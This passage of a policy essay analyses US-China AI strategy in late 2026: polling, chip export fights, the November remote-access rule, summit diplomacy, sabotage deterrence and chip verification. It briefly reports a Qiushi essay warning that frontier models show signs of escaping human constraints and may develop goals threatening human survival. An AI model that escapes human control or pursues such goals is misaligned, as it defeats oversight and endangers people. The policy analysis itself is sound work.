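Students risking a few dollars may also gamble in ways that a president risking a nuclear war would not. It is less clear whether governments would make fewer mistakes than students, because advisers might talk a leader out of a senseless attack, but agencies might also compete to recommend one. Players in Two Moonshots do argue as a group, but they don't answer to voters or have to keep working with the same colleagues afterward.

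## Public opinion and domestic politics

An American promise to share AGI's benefits with China, or a threat to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, might have to last for decades, through many elections. Polls give some idea of which policy voters would tolerate, although pollsters have rarely asked about either directly.

### Racing, restraint and treaties

In late June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. According to Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

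Pew didn't mention the possible downsides of staying ahead in its question. When pollsters do mention them, voters seem to care less about winning. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April most voters preferred stricter rules for AI, even if the United States might lose its lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result, though the campaign that paid for that poll represents artists whose work AI threatens.

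Voters who would accept slower AI development may reject it if China does not slow down. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on them. This roughly fits Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

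An AI treaty with inspections polls well in the United States. In February 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked respondents about a treaty under which humans could always shut down large AI systems and an international agency would inspect them. Respondents read arguments for and against before they answered. The program's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 77% were in favour, including 71% of Republicans. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports about two-thirds support in both parties in nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed.

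However, the 2024 question didn't mention China, which opponents of a real treaty would bring up. Polls on an AI treaty with China are hard to find. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports fairly broad support for cooperating with Beijing, but the June 2025 survey covered diplomatic issues in general.

Many Americans also misjudge who is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced and 12% thought the United States was. A president who offered China a share of the benefits to reassure it would first have to explain to many voters why a country they think is ahead needs reassurance.

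### Sharing with China

No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether China should get part of the profits from AGI. The closest questions are about technology. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) and a YouGov survey (2026) for American Compass, a conservative think tank, cover limits on sales. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) includes a question about a trade, and China's state-owned China Daily (2026) reports one about working together.

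| Pollster or outlet | Whom and when | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs | About 1,000 adults, spring 2026 | Prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China | 69% in favour |
| American Compass | 1,000 registered voters, May 2026 | Sell AI chips to China | 58% would ban all sales, 33% would sell only older chips, 9% would sell the best |
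| Reagan Institute | Half of 1,254 adults, May–June 2026 | Ease limits on technology with possible military uses, in return for rare earths and farm purchases | 48% support, 44% oppose |
| China Daily | Americans, reported in February 2026 | Join forces on innovation "that benefits both countries and the world" | 65% support |

Americans support sharing much more when they get something in return. The polls used different wording and samples, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the effect. The Reagan Institute's four-point lead could also be due to chance, because only about 600 people answered the question. More of them were strongly opposed (24%) than strongly in favour (15%), which matters because legislators hear mostly from people who feel strongly.

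Voters seem to like the idea of a deal with China more than the concessions it might contain. In the American Compass survey, 66% wanted Trump to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation, and only 12% wanted a hard line. Even the strongest hawks preferred a deal by 55% to 24%. But 70% of the whole sample thought that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its army, and that helping one can therefore help the other. American Compass wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, but its question gave both sides of the argument.

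Americans hesitate to share sensitive technology even with countries that aren't rivals. In a July 2026 poll of 1,559 adults, YouGov (2026) found that 31% approved of helping Saudi Arabia develop civilian nuclear energy and 44% disapproved. On this evidence, money or new medicines might be easier to share than chips, though nobody has tested that.

Any payment to China would also compete with demands for money at home. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that most expected AI to reduce jobs. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 41% of employed people worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. A worker who had lost a job to AI might reasonably ask why China should be paid first. AGI might eventually make it easy to pay both China and displaced workers, but China would want some of the money before then.

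### Attacks on foreign AI projects

Polls on bombing or hacking another country's AI facilities are equally hard to find. The closest is a 2024 survey described by Time, in which half of voters thought the United States should use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. Those voters may well have had inspections or export controls in mind rather than attacks.

Iran gives a better idea of how Americans react to a real preventive attack. In the Reagan Institute's survey, 54% approved of that year's military action against Iran and 45% disapproved. But among the half of the sample that answered more detailed questions, 64% thought it extremely or very important to end the conflict as quickly as possible, even if the United States did not fully achieve its main goals. About 70% were extremely or very concerned about energy prices. China could hurt Americans far more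 than Iran can, so support for attacking its data centres might disappear much faster.

When asked to choose a general principle, 46% of respondents preferred acting decisively before threats grow, and 49% preferred restraint. A president could probably find enough support to begin an attack, but might not keep it for long.

Security professionals are also unsure. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists between April and July. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. Most (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation with China. Respondents split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system. They also saw no mechanism for turning a warning of lost control into a decision. The sample isn't random, but people like these would have to decide whether a rival had crossed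 a red line.

### The price of conceding and the price of bluffing

Political scientists have long suspected that hawks can make peace more easily than doves. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited China in 1972. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), a survey experiment in which Americans read about a dispute with China and a president known as either a hawk or a dove. Hawks had a domestic political advantage when they sought better relations, perhaps because voters assume that a hawk must have a good reason to concede and isn't just doing so out of habit, as a dove might.

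The leader best able to win Americans' support for a promise to China may be a hawk, whom Beijing has reason to distrust. Beijing might trust a successor from the other party more, but that successor would lack a hawk's protection against charges of weakness at home when the payments came up for renewal.

Leaders also lose public approval when they don't carry out their threats. In Michael Tomz's 2007 experiment, some Americans read that the president had stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others that the president had threatened to intervene and then backed down. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Later work by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that this increase is smaller if the president says new information justified the change. Intelligence about AI projects is so uncertain that a president could nearly always claim to have new information,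 which makes a sabotage threat easier to abandon and so less believable.

In a 2015 experiment, Jack Levy and colleagues also tested how voters judge a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. Voters punished this, but less than backing down from a threat. If the same is true of AI, public opinion gives a leader more reason to carry out a threat of sabotage than to keep a promise not to attack a rival that complies, even though such assurances are what Pauly describes as missing.

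Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe published similar experiments from China in 2019. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after their government explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague tough talk even when the government then did nothing. Chinese leaders therefore have a domestic reason to keep any red lines on AI vague, whether or not vagueness deters the United States. All these experiments concern military or territorial disputes, and people might care less about a data centre than about an invasion.

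### Public payments and secret preparations

Congress has to approve federal spending, usually every year. Even if a payment to China had a 95% chance of surviving each annual vote, it would have only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. Congress nearly withheld the money for North Korea's fuel oil, and a share of AGI's profits would be a much larger target.

Sabotage needs far less domestic consent than a promise of benefits. For a covert operation, American law requires the president to sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees, or in the most sensitive cases only eight congressional leaders. The money comes from classified budgets, and the agencies already exist. According to press reports, the operation behind Stuxnet began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. Obama later made a nuclear deal with Iran, and the next president withdrew from it.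 These are only two cases, but the difference makes sense because a new president can continue a covert programme without having to defend it in public, as he would a deal.

Secrecy preserves the ability to attack better than it preserves deterrence, because each new president can quietly stop repeating the threat. Sharing benefits burdens a government every year, even when it works, while a threat becomes a heavy burden only if it fails. Politicians who expect to leave office within a few years may therefore prefer threats even when sharing would be safer.

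If a government carried out a threat, private companies would suffer many of the losses. American and Chinese firms own most of the data centres that the other side might attack in return, and many depend on customers or suppliers in the other country. They would have strong reasons to lobby against an attack, but might have no chance to if it were covert.

### The fight in Congress over chips

Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over whether China should be allowed to buy advanced American chips. Trump had decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. White House adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to develop its own. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the rules would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips of this class, about twice what its own factories would probably make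 in 2026.

Members of both parties objected. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers fill American orders first. The Senate passed it in October 2025, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports, but negotiators dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a stronger bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2. It would ban sales to China of chips more powerful than the H200 and give Congress 30 days to object before the government licensed any H200 sales.

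In July the Senate included this act and two others in its defence bill. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the other two would require ways to detect smuggled chips and would limit China's access to chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. A report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) names Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, as the leading supporters. Banks had presented his bill as support for Trump's policy. He said in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that the winner of the AI race would determine "the future of global military superiority".

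The September summit didn't end the dispute. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi. Measures proposed for the defence bill would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval supporters needed to add the measures to the final bill. By early December Congress had not passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

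Legislators' opposition to these chip sales is discouraging for anyone who hopes to share AI technology with China. China would have paid for the chips, the US Treasury would have taken a quarter of the price, and a hawkish president supported the sales. Legislators who oppose selling chips on those terms are unlikely to support giving them away. A rich company also lobbied for the sales, while a proposal to share AGI's profits might have no such backer.

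But the fight is a harsher test than most benefit-sharing plans would face, because chips directly strengthen a rival's AI programme and China wasn't offering to restrain that programme in return. Legislators might object less to sharing cash or access to medical AI, especially if inspectors had confirmed that China was restraining its programme. The fight also shows that Congress can limit a president more easily through a must-pass bill than by objecting to individual sales. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales since the 1970s and have never stopped a sale this way. Committee leaders have more influence earlier in the process, because the State Department generally doesn't go ahead with a sale while one of them objects.

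### What China's leaders would have to sell at home

Beijing publicly objected to the chip bills (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But it was reluctant to accept the chips that Washington already allowed it to buy. In December 2025 it told its technology companies to pause their orders for the H200, and the Chicago Council reported in May that the sales had yet to happen. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told Chinese state media in January that China would remain determined to innovate independently even if it imported Nvidia's chips. He described importing as a way to catch up and perhaps take the lead. A benefit would do little to encourage restraint if the recipient used it this way.

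The Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 people in China between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents expected equal treatment from the United States and would support retaliating against new export sanctions even if doing so hurt China, according to the Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026). They may have answered cautiously because China punishes dissent. Still, a deal that gave China 1% of an American-led project would be hard to present as equal treatment.

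The two publics also see China's aims differently. The Chicago Council found that 78% of Americans think China wants to play a dominant role in the world. In a 2025 poll of the Chinese public, 41% said China should be the dominant leader and 48% preferred a shared role. A shared arrangement might be easier to defend in China than Americans assume, although the Chinese public doesn't decide what its government wants.

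Xi Jinping faces no elections and no term limit, so he could keep a promise for longer than an American president could. Chinese officials would have to worry about who came after Trump. Xi could also break a promise without asking a legislature or answering to an independent court, so American officials would have to worry about what he wanted.

### Making a promise survive elections

The simplest way governments have tried to make payments harder to stop is to approve many years of money at once. In 2024 Congress approved $7.1 billion over 20 years for Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau, which in return let the United States keep other countries' armed forces out of their territory. These payments don't depend on a new vote every year. But the three countries are tiny and friendly. Congress has never promised a major rival anything similar, and it could repeal such a law if relations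 became bad enough.

A treaty would be more credible than a president's personal promise, but it needs 67 votes in the Senate. The New START nuclear treaty with Russia got 71 in 2010, after Obama had agreed to spend heavily on modernising American nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might need a similar concession to hawks, such as more money for American data centres, which could alarm China. Even after ratification, a later president could withdraw.

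Describing the payment as a purchase of security may help more. In November 1991 two leading Democrats, Les Aspin and Sam Nunn, dropped a plan to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the collapsing Soviet Union because the plan was so unpopular. Within weeks Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar had presented the spending as a way to protect Americans, and Congress kept funding the programme for more than two decades.

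The best precedent may be the 1993 deal in which the United States agreed to buy uranium from 500 tons of Russian weapons material, diluted for use in power stations. This gave the United States fuel as well as security. American power companies bought the fuel, so their customers covered most of the cost and Congress didn't have to approve a large payment to Russia every year. The deal ran for its full 20 years, through three American presidencies and the 2008 war in Georgia. Nobody has tried this with AI, but the United States could, for example, rent computing power in Chinese data centres that inspectors had confirmed were not training frontier models. China would earn money for as long as it held back, and Americans would get computing power in return. However, Russia was selling material it no longer needed, while China would be giving up the use of machines it badly wants.

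## What the AI competition of late 2026 shows

MAIM can work only if rival governments can see each other's AI projects and damage them. Benefit sharing needs a leading state that is willing to give something up. Public evidence from 2026 is relevant to both conditions, although much of what people say about American and Chinese intentions is still guesswork.

### Whether rivals can see each other's projects

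Arnold thinks MAIM could work, but only if the United States and China get much better at observing each other. In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that the things easiest to watch are a poor guide to progress. Satellites can spot data centres and analysts can estimate chip supplies, but neither reveals better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, and an analyst who looked only at China's chip supply would have underestimated it.

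Speed makes this harder, because a lab might make a breakthrough and deploy it while the rival government's intelligence agencies were still working out what had happened. Arnold worries that both governments would know this, and that each might attack first because it expected the other to. There are also many labs to watch, with at least a dozen in America developing frontier models in 2025. Watching them closely requires access that would also let a spy steal a model, so a government that catches a spy may not know whether the spy came to watch or to steal.

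MAIM's defenders can reply that AI projects leak information. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most AI companies, and they expect an intelligence recursion to last months or years, which would give spies time to notice it. Arnold largely agrees about security at American companies and thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab, but this is an analysts' judgement that the public cannot check.

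The reply is weaker for American spying on China. Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate, because the Chinese state can watch its citizens far more closely than the United States can. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Americans can test the finished models, but a finished model reveals little about what its developer is training now. China could therefore probably detect an American bid for dominance more easily than the United States could detect a Chinese one.

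### Whether data centres are still exposed

The largest data centres are still easy to find. The research group Epoch AI tracks many of the American ones using public satellite images and building permits. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, describes builders moving to places with plentiful electricity, such as Texas, Quebec and China's renewable energy hubs. Some of these sites are far from big cities, as the MAIM proposal recommends, but the builders chose them for the electricity.

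However, training is becoming less concentrated. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train a model across both. An attack on one of them would slow such a project but might not stop it. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so an American attack on a Chinese training run might have to hit a data centre in a neutral country such as Malaysia.

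Data centres can also be built underground. Tencent has run one in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou since 2018, although it designed the site before today's much hotter AI chips existed. Overall, sabotage still looks feasible, but one successful attack would probably achieve less than it would have in early 2025.

### The size of the lead

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Zhou thinks the gap is still narrowing and notes that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison.

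These estimates compare released models. American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may too, so outsiders can't measure the gap between the two countries' best models.

At the present pace, a lead of a few months is far too small to give anyone a decisive advantage, but recursive self-improvement could change that. If it made research ten times faster, a developer that began it three months before its rival would make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before the rival's research sped up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a small lead also makes a sharing deal harder, because a state that is nearly level with its rival would rather race.

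Outsiders can't easily tell how close a recursion is, because developers do most of this work in private. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may have begun, but coding agents that help human researchers are not yet fully automated research. Some developers in China are openly aiming for full automation. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither company has shown that it can do this.

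jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but don't yet take superintelligence seriously. If China's leaders think the same way, Delaney's first premise for MAIM may fail, because they would not expect an American lead to leave them powerless. They would then have less reason to sabotage American projects, but also less reason to give up anything for a promise of good treatment. An impression of companies is weak evidence about a government, though.

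### What the two countries share

The clearest example of sharing goes from China to the United States, and no government promised it. Zhou notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have published the full weights of leading models, which anyone who follows the licence can download and run without paying for access. The developers also run the models for paying customers, at a small fraction of the price of comparable American models. Some sharing also goes the other way. In August 2026 Meta released an open version of its strongest model, called Muse Glimmer.

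Americans can keep the models they have downloaded whatever Beijing decides, so this benefit is unusually hard to revoke. But it gives them little assurance about future models, because the companies publish weights for commercial reasons and any of them could withhold its next one, particularly if it were much more powerful.

The main recent American offer to China has been the chance to buy chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* defended Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, partly because AI progress seemed to have plateaued. The models of 2026 have shown that it had not. By November American policy was tightening again, at least toward Chinese companies that use American chips abroad.

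### The chip rule of 19 November

American export controls had a large gap. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Companies now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so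 roughly 760 of them reach the limit, far fewer than the tens of thousands or more that developers use to train the largest models. Data centres that work together as one count as a single site, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into several smaller ones.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. It repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, but the Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

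BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from evading existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. It doesn't say the rule aims to stop China from reaching AGI, though the rule may slow Chinese developers if BIS refuses most licences.

The rule fits neither approach. China would lose a benefit it already pays for, which is the opposite of benefit sharing. The rule also differs from the threat in MAIM, because it isn't tied to anything China could stop doing. A Chinese company that promised not to begin an intelligence recursion would face the same restriction as one that had just begun. Washington could have offered to keep access open in return for inspections or limits on training. It may still do this through licences, but has not said it will.

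### Three months of diplomacy

During the same period, the two governments were talking more about AI than they had for years. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, includes the dialogue on AI and the channel for AI incidents. According to the list, the two armed forces will also conclude an agreement on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same channel.

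Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim countries. According to China's official record, *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Trump suggested more cooperation in fields including farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The record contains no commitment by either country to share technology or profits.

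The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese record contains neither agreement.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
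|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Using the term "super intelligence" for AI, September | Agreed | Not on the list of outcomes |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Agreed, according to Trump | Not mentioned |
| People in military decisions that use AI, November | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi said only that AI must stay under human control |

Short official records leave a lot out, so the missing items don't prove that Trump and Bessent were wrong. But they mean the guardrails are so far an American description of a private conversation, with no published terms. The new vocabulary could also cause trouble later, because if "super intelligence" means any AI, a promise about it could cover everything from a chatbot to a system that could overpower a nuclear state.

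Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the same summit, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Rejecting global rules is consistent with wanting a deal with China alone, but such a deal would not restrain a third country.

The incident channel could reduce false alarms, for example by letting a government ask about a suspicious cyberattack before it retaliates. But it will help only if the other government answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

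### What the warning in Qiushi means

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on 27 November, after the summit.

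The warning is good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss loss of control openly, but it doesn't show that Xi has decided to act on it. Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development or threaten data centres. The essay blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, which it says have reduced trust and held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, and building trust from there.

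This order resembles Kydd's model of reassurance, but cooperation on weather warnings probably requires too little sacrifice to show whether a state is hostile. It could still create the working relationships that officials need for harder forms of cooperation.

Outside analysts Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du suggest another place to start. In UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), they argue that the two countries could cooperate to contain AI-caused cyber incidents without trusting each other, sharing frontier models or slowing down. They think Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears falling further behind. Both fears are plausible, but they are the analysts' interpretation of each government's thinking.

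### Whether any government has adopted either approach

No government has publicly adopted MAIM or a promise to share AGI's benefits with a rival. The United States and China both spy on foreign technology and prepare for cyberwar, but neither has said that it would disable an AI project that passed a specified threshold. A secret policy may exist, but it could not deter a rival that didn't know about it. China aims its new World AI Cooperation Organization and its AI partnerships mostly at developing countries, while the American government is trying to sell American technology widely but keep the most sensitive parts from China.

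American policy in late 2026 is closest to the other two parts of the strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues, nonproliferation and competitiveness. It has little of the restraint that was supposed to make the standoff stable. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relationship.

### How far verification has come

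Both approaches need ways to check where AI chips are, what they are doing, and whether a country has undeclared chips. Engineers have made the most progress on location. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help customers confirm where their chips were. Such software can time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres. This can show that a chip has left its approved country, but not what it is computing.

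Checking the computation is harder. Yonadav Shavit described one method in 2023. Chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, ask the developer how it had trained the model, and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. Suppose a country used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips kept evidence of it. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method would not detect a run on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

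*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND review of the whole field by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. An evader might have to defeat several of them at once. But the review also finds that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheats. This supports Arnold's concern that better tools could arrive after AI progress has passed the point where states needed them.

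In the meantime, enforcement of the November chip rule depends heavily on paperwork and companies' checks on their customers, because the licence requirement applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of how a customer will use the chips. This may be enough to limit ordinary commercial rentals, but a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre, or to close its own AGI programme in return for a promise, would need far better evidence.

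Distrust of the monitoring tools is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China is unlikely to rely on a monitoring device designed only by Americans, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese one. Both would probably want their own engineers to help design the device and take samples apart.
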